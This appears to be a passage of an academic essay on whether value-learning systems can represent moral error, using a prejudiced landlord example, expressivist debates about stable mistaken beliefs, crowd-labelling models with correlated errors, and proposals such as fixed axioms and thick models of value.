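If only reflective values count, a moral value again counts as an error when the person would give it up after better information and reflection. A bad value that would survive that reflection still counts as correct. Moral philosophers have debated a similar problem since 2007, and their replies either leave it unsolved or rely on a standard other than the person's own reflection.

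### The landlord on reflection

A designer who is reluctant to overrule the landlord could appeal to the landlord's own better judgement. The system would aim at R\*, the reward function the landlord would have if he knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them, instead of R, the one he has now. Any gap between R and R\* is a mistake in his values, even if he acts on R perfectly.

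Suppose the landlord wants local tenants for their own sake, but would lose this preference after a year of living next to foreign neighbours. The preference doesn't rest on false beliefs, so correcting them would not change it. But his R\* contains only the record, so the whole penalty of 1.75 is now a mistake. A system pursuing R\* would pick the better-qualified foreigner every time.

Another landlord might spend the same year next to the same neighbours, learn every relevant fact, vividly imagine being turned away, and still want local tenants. His R\* is the same as his R, so the system has no error to correct. But his preference is as wrong as the first landlord's, because we stipulated that where an applicant comes from is morally irrelevant.

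| Penalty for being foreign, now | Penalty after reflection | Choices per 100 mixed cases that count as mistakes | What a system pursuing R\* does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0 | 90 | Picks the better record |
| 1.75 | 0.4 | 90 | Picks the better record, but the local in every tie |
| 1.75 | 1.75 | 10 | Picks the local |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 81 | Picks the local |

Reflection makes the landlord in the last row worse. At present he mildly prefers locals, and with β at 2.94 he gives the flat to a better-qualified foreigner 81 times in 100. After thinking it through, he decides that a consistent person would always put the town first. The system would then treat his 81 fair choices as mistakes. Reflection could also make Huckleberry Finn worse. If it brought his feelings into line with his principles, he would hand Jim over, but if it made him more sensitive to Jim, he might drop the principles.

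The repair makes some moral errors learnable. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar landlords lost the preference completely after living next to foreign neighbours for a year, and the other 40 kept it in full. A system could then estimate a probability of 0.6 that this landlord's preference is a mistake. On average, picking the better-qualified foreigner would be worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 units more to the landlord's reflective self than picking the local. The foreigner would be the better choice whenever that probability was above about 0.43.

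### How Blackburn explains moral doubt

The debate in moral philosophy began with expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism which holds that moral judgements express desire-like attitudes instead of describing the world. On this view, someone who says that stealing is wrong expresses disapproval of stealing. It is hard to see how such an attitude could be mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, points out that if I want the cat to be on the mat and it isn't, I am unsatisfied but need not have made a mistake.

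The philosopher Simon Blackburn wanted expressivists to be able to talk about moral truth and error as other people do, a project he called quasi-realism. Truth is easier to explain than error, because quasi-realists can hold that "it is true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "stealing is wrong". But Gamester (2022) observes in *Fallibility without Facts* that this only lets me restate my judgements in new words. It doesn't explain what I am thinking when I suspect one of them is mistaken.

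Blackburn's explanation, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), starts from qualities he admires: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this account, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong, but thinks they may be mistaken, worries that improving in these ways would change their mind.

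### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains many of our doubts but argues that it does not explain the deepest ones. Egan calls a belief stable if its holder would keep it through every change they would regard as an improvement.

1. There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know, before looking at any evidence, I will never make.
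2. People can have moral beliefs that are both stable and mistaken.
3. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
4. If my belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to abandon it.
5. So none of my moral beliefs can be both stable and mistaken.
6. Other people's beliefs can be, so I have a guarantee that they lack, which contradicts the first premise.

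Bex-Priestley illustrates the second premise with a perfectly coherent Caligula, who thinks it right to torture people and whose mind would not be changed by any change he would welcome. An expressivist can still call Caligula mistaken, judging him by improvements the expressivist admires. When I judge my own beliefs, the improvements I admire are the ones I would welcome.

Some philosophers would deny that Caligula is possible. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, describes an "optimistic rationalist" who believes that the facts and some minimal rules of rationality would settle every moral disagreement. If that were true, and everyone settled on the right values, no landlord's prejudice could survive reflection and R\* would be a good target. Lenman assumes that the optimistic rationalist is wrong. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, adds that even a fully informed, sensitive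 and imaginative person does not seem guaranteed to know every moral truth.

The argument also depends on what counts as a series of improvements. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge (2015) notes that the believer might endorse every step by their present standards, by the standards they will have at the end, or by the standards they have when they take each step. Suppose the landlord would refuse to meet foreign families today, but would agree after reading a history of his town, and the meetings would end his prejudice. By his present standards, the meetings are not an improvement, so the prejudice is stable. If he judges each step when he comes to it, the meetings are an improvement and the prejudice is unstable. The prejudice is also unstable by the standards he would have at the end, but by those standards joining a cult would count as an improvement too, provided he was glad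 of it afterwards.

Ridge prefers to judge each step at the time, because a believer has no rational way to abandon a belief that survives every such series. A designer has to make the same choice before R\* is well defined.

### Could a stable belief still be mistaken?

In *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, a reply to Egan, Blackburn (2009) denied that his own account commits him to this asymmetry. As Ridge and Bex-Priestley explain, he accused Egan of confusing changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. The third premise is about actual improvements, while the fourth is about what the believer would regard as improvements. A prejudiced person might see nothing to gain from meeting foreigners, so the prejudice could be stable even though a real improvement would remove it.

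Ridge agrees that Egan ran the two together, but thinks the problem remains. Sebastian Köhler had made the same complaint earlier in 2015, arguing that Blackburn never said what state of mind someone is in when they think "I might be stably mistaken". For an expressivist, calling a change an improvement expresses approval of it. As Bex-Priestley reports Köhler's argument, the person would have to think both that a belief will survive every change they approve of and that it might not. Köhler concluded that the thought is inconsistent.

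Blackburn also argued that if a belief is false, replacing it with the truth is an improvement. This guarantees that any belief that survives every improvement is true. But Beddor objects that this argument makes Blackburn's account circular, because the account then explains error in terms of improvement and improvement in terms of avoiding error.

Ridge replied to Köhler's charge of inconsistency with the example of dropping a pen. Someone can be confident that a pen would fall if dropped and still allow that it might not, because "would" concerns what happens in circumstances like the actual ones, while "might" covers everything they haven't ruled out with certainty. Similarly, Ridge is confident that reflection would never overturn his belief that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, but he can't completely rule out that it could. Only someone certain that no improvement could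 overturn a belief would have to think it immune from error. Ridge thinks anyone that certain is smug, whether or not they are an expressivist. He acknowledges that his reply needs an expressivist account of degrees of moral confidence, which he doesn't supply.

This explains how I can doubt a belief that I expect to keep, but Egan's case requires the belief to be stable and mistaken at once. Gamester points out that a pen that would fall might not fall, but it can't both fall and not fall. For the same reason, on Ridge's account, a belief can't both survive every improvement and fail to. Bex-Priestley reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks an expressivist has to accept that if one of their moral judgements is stable, it is necessarily true, even if they don't know which ones are stable.

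Beddor avoids this by dropping Blackburn's explanation. On his account, "I might be mistaken" expresses some confidence that the belief is false. Someone can then be unsure whether eating meat is wrong even while supposing that their disapproval would survive idealisation, because they are unsure about eating meat, not about what their idealised self would think.

An expressivist then has to explain moral uncertainty as more than weak disapproval, because weak disapproval could mean being half sure that eating meat is very wrong or quite sure that it is slightly wrong. Beddor separates the two by treating the judgement as an attitude towards blame. The severity of the blame represents how wrong the act seems, and how strongly the person favours blaming represents how sure they are.

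Garrett Lam also took up the problem in *Making Quasi-Realists Admit of Fundamental Moral Fallibility* (2020). Beddor reads Lam, like Blackburn, as explaining moral doubt in terms of idealised conditions. If that reading is right, Lam faces Beddor's question of how a belief that survives idealisation could still be mistaken.

### Is the asymmetry a fault?

Other philosophers have asked whether the asymmetry matters. Lenman treats smugness as a vice in moral conversation, and a complete lack of confidence in one's own convictions as the opposite vice. People avoid both by being as open as they ask others to be. Expressivists can do that, so Lenman does not consider expressivism smug.

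Lenman thinks that irresolvable disagreements between people are rare. As a clear example, he imagines the Others, clever beings on a distant planet whose morality is alien and perhaps horrible. Asked whether they are wrong, he answers, "Not really, they are just very different." He argues that moral discussion exists to help people live together, and that nobody has to live with the Others.

Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the Others arrived on Earth. The landlord's case raises the same difficulty, since the applicants he rejects have to live in his town. He might listen to them as openly as he expects them to listen to him and still want local tenants afterwards. His openness would not show that his preference is right.

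Bex-Priestley accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes anyone smug in the ordinary sense. He believes that any of his moral views might be wrong, including the ones he holds most firmly. The only thing he cannot coherently believe is that his false views are beyond correction, and he welcomes this as an answer to the sceptic who suspects that we are all hopelessly cut off from the moral truth. He can't say in advance that Caligula's false views are correctable too, but he can find out whether other people are like Caligula by getting to know them, and he has never met anyone who was.

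According to Gamester, this is half right. If Caligula is less sensitive and less imaginative than I am, I have a reason to trust my own reflection more than his. But if someone's outlook seems to me as good as mine, and reflection would still lead us to opposite conclusions, it would be arbitrary to think that only the other person could be stably mistaken. Gamester proposes that when equally reasonable outlooks lead to opposite conclusions, neither conclusion is determinately correct.

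Under this proposal, whether the landlord's preference can be determinately wrong depends on whether his outlook counts as reasonable. If it does, and reflection would lead him to favour locals but lead a fair landlord to favour the better record, then turning foreigners away is not determinately wrong. If it doesn't, his preference can be determinately wrong, but someone must first judge his outlook unreasonable. Gamester agrees that whether an outlook is reasonable is itself a normative question.

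### What carries over to a learning target

Egan's argument concerns how people regard their own beliefs, while a designer is defining a variable for a system that will serve someone else. The charge of smugness therefore does not apply, so long as each person's reflection sets that person's target. Reflective values are then correct for the person who holds them, whether that is the landlord or Caligula, so nobody has a guarantee that others lack. In effect, the designer has given up the second premise and kept the first. Bex-Priestley describes this position as a kind of relativism, and he rejects it because he can't believe that Caligula is right about torture.

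The immunity carries over, and it is stricter for the designer than for the philosophers. Blackburn explains only what people are thinking when they worry about being mistaken. Bex-Priestley likewise says that ideal observers believe what is true, without claiming that their beliefs make it true. But a designer who makes R\* the target defines correctness as whatever the person would value on reflection. Calling the landlord's reflective preference mistaken would then mean that R\* differs from R\*, which is a contradiction.

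Ridge's distinction between "would" and "might" is still useful, because a system can be uncertain about what R\* is. In the example with 100 similar landlords, the system assigned a probability of 0.6 to the preference fading and 0.4 to it surviving. But it can't assign any of that 0.4 to the possibility that the preference survives and is wrong. Beddor's account would allow this possibility, but only by treating what is right as a separate question from what anyone would value on reflection.

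Bex-Priestley's reassurance doesn't apply here. It depends on the first person, since I can't coherently think of my own false beliefs as beyond correction. The designer is judging someone else's preference, and can coherently think that the landlord's stable preference is wrong, just as Bex-Priestley can think this about Caligula's. But a system with R\* as its target has no way to take the designer's judgement into account.

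Reflection may also fail to produce a single R\*. Bex-Priestley describes someone who admires an ideal observer, who in turn admires another, and so on until the chain reaches somebody who sees no room for improvement. He notes that the chain could instead go on forever, run in a circle, or fork. The landlord might become fair if he first got to know his foreign neighbours, but more prejudiced if he first joined a residents' association, and he might approve of each step on both paths. His values before reflecting don't determine which path counts, so the designer would have to choose.

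A designer could try to avoid all this by making their own list of which changes are improvements. If the list included a change that would end the landlord's prejudice, the prejudice would count as an error even though he would never welcome the change. But this brings back Egan's asymmetry, because the landlord's most settled values could now be wrong by the designer's standard while the designer's own could not. A designer from the Missouri of Twain's childhood might have listed respect for slaveholders' property as an improvement. If only real improvements counted, as Blackburn answered, R\* would be correct by definition, but the designer would have to know what is right to tell which changes belong on the list.

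## What would a model need in order to represent moral error?

A model needs a variable for what is right, separate from what the person values, and an assumption about how the two are connected. The variable is easy to add, but the assumption is harder to justify, because people's choices are evidence about what is right only if their values tend to be right, and choice data cannot show that they do.

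### Adding a moral variable

The smallest extension of a descriptive model puts M, the reward function with the right values, in front of the person's own reward function R:

P(M, R, a) = P(M) × P(R|M) × P(a|R).

The last factor is an ordinary choice model, such as the Boltzmann model, and gives the probability of the choices a for someone who values R. The middle factor lets the model represent moral error, because it gives the probability that someone holds the values R if M is right. P(M) is the designer's opinion about what is right before seeing any behaviour.

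Suppose the system considers only two possibilities for M. Either only the record should count, or being foreign should count 1.75 units against an applicant. We stipulated that the first is correct, but the designer hasn't built that in, so the system starts by giving them even odds. The designer does assume that a landlord's values match M with probability r = 0.7. If the system can rule out a planner that penalises foreigners, the landlord's 200 choices make it practically certain that his reward function favours locals. The odds that locals should be favoured then rise to 7 to 3. The system therefore assigns a probability of 0.3 to the landlord's values being wrong, which a descriptive model could not do.

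Once the system has worked out R, another million choices would not change that 0.3, because choices are evidence about M only through R. One person's behaviour can multiply the odds on M by at most r/(1 − r), so if r is 0.5 it is no evidence about M. The 0.3 also depends on the designer's starting opinion. If the designer had favoured going by the record at 9 to 1, the system would put the probability of the landlord's moral error at 0.79.

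A model that can represent a moral error won't necessarily correct it. A system that pursues M and starts from even odds would conclude that the landlord is probably right, and it would keep picking locals.

The designer could also leave R out and treat each choice as a noisy report about M, so that a single noise term absorbs both moral error and execution error. But the landlord's 90 choices for locals and 10 for foreigners would then count as 100 separate reports, whereas with R in the model they count as one landlord's opinion. At 70 per cent reliability, the 100 reports would favour putting locals first by more than 10^29 to 1.

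### Witnesses of unknown reliability

One landlord's opinion is weak evidence, so a designer might consult many people and treat each as a witness to what is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a model of this kind for medical records, to estimate how often each observer made mistakes when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method estimates the true responses from what the observers recorded, then estimates each observer's error rate by comparing the observer's records with them. It uses the error rates to improve the estimated responses and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

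*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse for combining labels from many people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several language models when each may have its own systematic bias.

The method can work without an answer key because reliable witnesses tend to agree with one another. For questions with two possible answers, Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, describe each witness by a number θ, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If two witnesses make independent mistakes, they agree with probability (1 + θ₁θ₂)/2.

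Suppose three witnesses are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, so that their θ values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first agrees with the second on 74 per cent of questions and with the third on 66 per cent, while the second and third agree on 62 per cent. These rates give the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, from which we can recover the first witness's reliability:

θ₁² = (θ₁θ₂ × θ₁θ₃) / θ₂θ₃ = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

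But θ₁ could be either 0.8 or −0.8, because three witnesses who were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three who were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Bonald and Combes prove that the data determine every witness's reliability if at least three witnesses do better or worse than chance and the average θ is positive. The second condition has to be assumed, because it cannot be tested from the answers.

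Reversing both a planner and its reward function left behaviour unchanged, and M has a similar symmetry. If M is one of two possibilities and each witness matches it with probability r, then (M, r) fits the data exactly as well as (not-M, 1 − r). The designer has to assume that r is above one half to learn anything about M.

In the town where 70 landlords are prejudiced and 30 are fair, that assumption gives the wrong answer. With r at 0.7, the model gives odds of about 500 trillion to 1 that locals should come first. With r at 0.3, it gives the same odds that only the record should count. Both versions fit the landlords' values equally well.

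Engineers usually assume that most annotators are right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) describes starting the calculation from error rates close to zero, to encode the belief that most annotators are consistent. This keeps the search near the solution in which their labels mean what they appear to mean. An engineer can test this belief for labels on dog photographs by checking some of the photographs, but can check moral answers only against other moral judgements, including the engineer's own.

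### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Even if people are usually right, they may make the same mistakes. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* explains that the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model is that, given the true answer, one person's response provides no further information about another's.

Suppose ten independent witnesses, each right 70 per cent of the time, all say that locals should come first. If that claim was as likely to be true as false before they spoke, the odds that they are right are now (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

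Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared culture fixes everyone's answer regardless of the truth, and that the culture is right half the time. If locals really should come first, the probability that all ten say so is

0.9 × 0.7^10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.075.

If they shouldn't, it is

0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050.

The odds fall to about 1.5 to 1. Ten independent witnesses would rarely all agree even if they were right, so a shared culture is the more likely explanation.

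| Number of witnesses, all agreeing | Odds that they are right, if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 13 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,800 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 23 million to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

Beyond the first few witnesses, unanimous agreement becomes weaker evidence as the group grows. A single dissenter can make the majority more credible. If nine witnesses agree and one does not, culture can't have fixed everyone's answer, and the odds in favour of the nine are about 880 to 1. This assumes that when culture fixes answers, nobody dissents. If each person has a one in ten chance of going against the culture, the same split gives odds of only about 7 to 1.

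Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem in juries. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, language and concepts. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) models jurors who respond to shared evidence instead of directly to the defendant's guilt or innocence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

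Twain's neighbours in Missouri shared an upbringing, just as these jurors share evidence. Asking more of them would have given a more precise measure of what the upbringing taught, but would not have shown whether it was right. Taking the upbringing as given would make their errors closer to independent, but each neighbour would then probably be wrong about slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. The more shared influences a model takes into account, the more likely it is to include circumstances in which most people are wrong.

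A designer can reduce the problem by choosing witnesses from different cultures. If the ten witnesses came from ten unrelated cultures, each with its own 10 per cent chance of determining its witness's answer, their agreement would give odds of about 1,900 to 1. This wouldn't help with an influence that all cultures share.

### Evolution as a shared cause

Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection is such an influence. Dale and Saad explain them with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they had taken a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. Joyce argues that our capacity for moral judgement evolved because it helped people cooperate, so we can explain our moral beliefs without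 supposing that any of them are true.

Sharon Street, another philosopher, argues that natural selection greatly influenced our values, and that there is no reason to think knowing independent moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. She concludes that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths. In terms of the witness model, Joyce and Street challenge the assumption that r is above one half. If r = 0.5, everyone's values provide no evidence about M, so Joyce and Street don't have to show that people are usually wrong.

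Some debunking arguments have narrower targets. Dale and Saad suggest that if evidence discredited some people's beliefs about insiders and outsiders, a designer might exclude preferences based on those beliefs. The landlord's preference for locals could be one such preference. They also warn that a system trained to reject tribal attitudes might reject the importance of friends and family. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide which kinds of partiality are acceptable.

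The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism describes a reply from the realist David Enoch that if cooperation and social bonds really are valuable, it is no coincidence that creatures who evolved to cooperate came to value them. On this account, people's values can be evidence about M even if M did not cause them. Other realists reply that evolution also shaped the abilities we use in mathematics and abstract physics, so an evolutionary origin does not by itself discredit a belief.

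Naturalist realists, who hold that moral facts are part of the natural world, can argue that these facts help cause our judgements. Nicholas Sturgeon argued that Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, since he would not have done it if he had not been depraved. People who saw the results and judged him depraved would then be responding, indirectly, to a moral fact. In the model, this would be a causal connection from M to R that could raise r above one half.

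These replies leave much open in the landlord's case. Unfair treatment may cause visible suffering, and seeing that suffering may lead people to judge the treatment unfair. But evolution may have favoured cooperation within a group at the expense of outsiders. People could then be reliable about how to treat neighbours but not foreigners, so a single r would be misleading. Enoch's reply also assumes that cooperation is valuable, and a sceptic will count that judgement as another product of evolution.

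Debunking arguments could also affect a system that has already learned good values. Dale and Saad argue that IRL alone would not stop such a system from abandoning those values when it encountered one. The system could try to learn from people how to respond, but experts disagree about the right response.

As a safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. Their simplest example uses three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained further to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Agreement among the copies may be weak evidence, because any mistake in their original training could affect all three. Dale and Saad also suggest using different architectures and training data, which would make the members' errors more independent.

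### Moral realism is optional

The extended model doesn't require moral realism, because M can be any standard that the person's own values do not determine. It could be a town's letting code, or the rules that landlords and applicants would agree to in a fair negotiation. If the code requires landlords to judge applicants by the record, the landlord's preference is a mistake by that standard, even if there are no moral facts.

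A written code also removes the need to guess r, since the designer can compare landlords' values with the code directly. But the code may be wrong, as the laws of slaveholding Missouri were.

Even if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, a particular moral belief can be mistaken. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, even though fully informed reflection on people's actual attitudes would eliminate that belief. The result of such reflection can serve as an M for one person's values as long as those values alone don't determine it.

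*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, argues that whether morality is "really true" makes no difference to what we should do. It proposes asking instead whether people would converge on the same values after considering many arguments. That question is empirical, and a realist and an anti-realist could agree on the answer. If everyone would converge on going by the record, M could be the point of convergence, and a landlord who now prefers locals would be in error.

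The two definitions of M give different results when people would not converge. If some landlords would still favour locals after hearing every argument, the convergence definition leaves M with no common point to represent, but a realist could still hold that those landlords are wrong. The essay replies that a realist with no widely convincing argument is hard to distinguish from someone who just wants to impose their values. This worry is about who should have power over a system, not whether M can represent the mistake.

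### Fixed moral axioms

A designer could avoid estimating r by building in part of M. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a system that learns all its norms from data can hold true moral beliefs only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite from bad data. Olson proposes building in a few abstract moral axioms, such as the worth of every human being. The system would still learn local customs from people, but it would accept a moral norm as its own only if it could justify that norm from an axiom.

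This separates a record of what a population believes from what the system itself judges to be right, much as the extended model separates R from M. A system with an axiom of equal human worth could learn that most landlords in a town prefer locals without concluding that they should.

Olson also suggests a test in which engineers first train the system on correct judgements, then on a second set that reverses them and adds false exceptions, such as one that permits harming people in a coffee shop. The system should revise its judgements about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but not about harming people.

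The designers set this standard, and the test would not reveal a mistake in it. They also write the judgements that the test treats as correct, so a system with the axiom that locals come first could keep that axiom through the second round of training and still pass. In the extended model, a fixed axiom is a claim about M with a starting probability of 1, so no evidence, good or bad, can change it.

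Olson acknowledges the objection that the axioms rest only on "because God says we should", with the designers in the role of God. He replies that very abstract axioms depend less on a particular society's outlook. But they also settle fewer questions. For example, the landlord might agree that everyone has equal worth and still deny that preferring local tenants conflicts with it. Olson grants that applying a principle takes a lot of experience of the world, for instance to decide what counts as harm.

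### Thick models of value

Another approach restricts what can count as a value without choosing the values themselves. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which record why people hold their values and how those values relate. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. A thick model might exclude addictions, passing fads and political slogans.

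Edelman and colleagues argue that correcting preferences for bias or missing information already relies on standards from outside the preferences, such as a view about what counts as full information. Their models make these standards explicit. One proposed rule counts a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. A model with this rule could represent a society's rejection of slavery as progress, while a list of preferences would show only that people had changed their minds.

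Moral Graph Elicitation is an existing method in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases. One case asks how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer looks beyond slogans for what people think deserves attention in that choice, such as whether the girl could talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

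Here the designers decide what form values can take, and the participants decide which ones are wiser. Participants can discover a mistake by recognising that a value leaves something out. An interview might reveal that the landlord prefers locals because he wants tenants who will look out for their neighbours. He might then accept that a foreigner could do this just as well.

But the landlord might describe his preference as loyalty to his community, and Edelman and colleagues list community among the values most people would recognise as legitimate. If the other participants shared his view of foreigners, they might judge it wise. The 89 per cent figure measures whether people thought the process was fair, not whether the values it selected were right. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

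### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a system should follow standards suited to its social role. A good assistant, for example, helps people pursue their own values but may refuse to harm others on their behalf. If the landlord's system acted as a letting agent, the standards for that role could require it to consider only an applicant's record. The landlord's preference for locals would then depart from M.

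*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also interprets the usual training of language models this way. Developers often ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so the annotators' choices are evidence about a standard rather than about what they personally want. The annotators are therefore witnesses in Dawid and Skene's sense, and they can all miss the same thing. The paper warns that if most annotators are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. It suggests choosing annotators whom the harm would affect most directly, since they often know more about it.

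For the landlord's system, this would mean asking foreign applicants. Their errors are less likely to match the landlords', so agreement between applicants and some of the landlords would be better evidence than agreement among the landlords alone. Like the landlords, the applicants have an interest in the answer, and a designer would have to allow for both interests.

Under the paper's proposal, everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards and justify them to one another. Someone could then point out a mistake by showing that a standard is unfair to them. This is possible only if M is a fair agreement, rather than whatever the parties happen to agree on.

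When people cannot agree, the paper suggests working out what they would agree to, or letting each person use a separate system if this has little effect on others. Separate systems would not help the applicants, because a landlord's system decides whether they get a home. Designers would have to estimate the outcome of a fair negotiation, and their estimate could repeat the prejudice it is meant to correct.

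Much also depends on who takes part. In the Missouri of Twain's childhood, Jim could have explained what was wrong with the town's standards, but the people who set them would not have given him a say.
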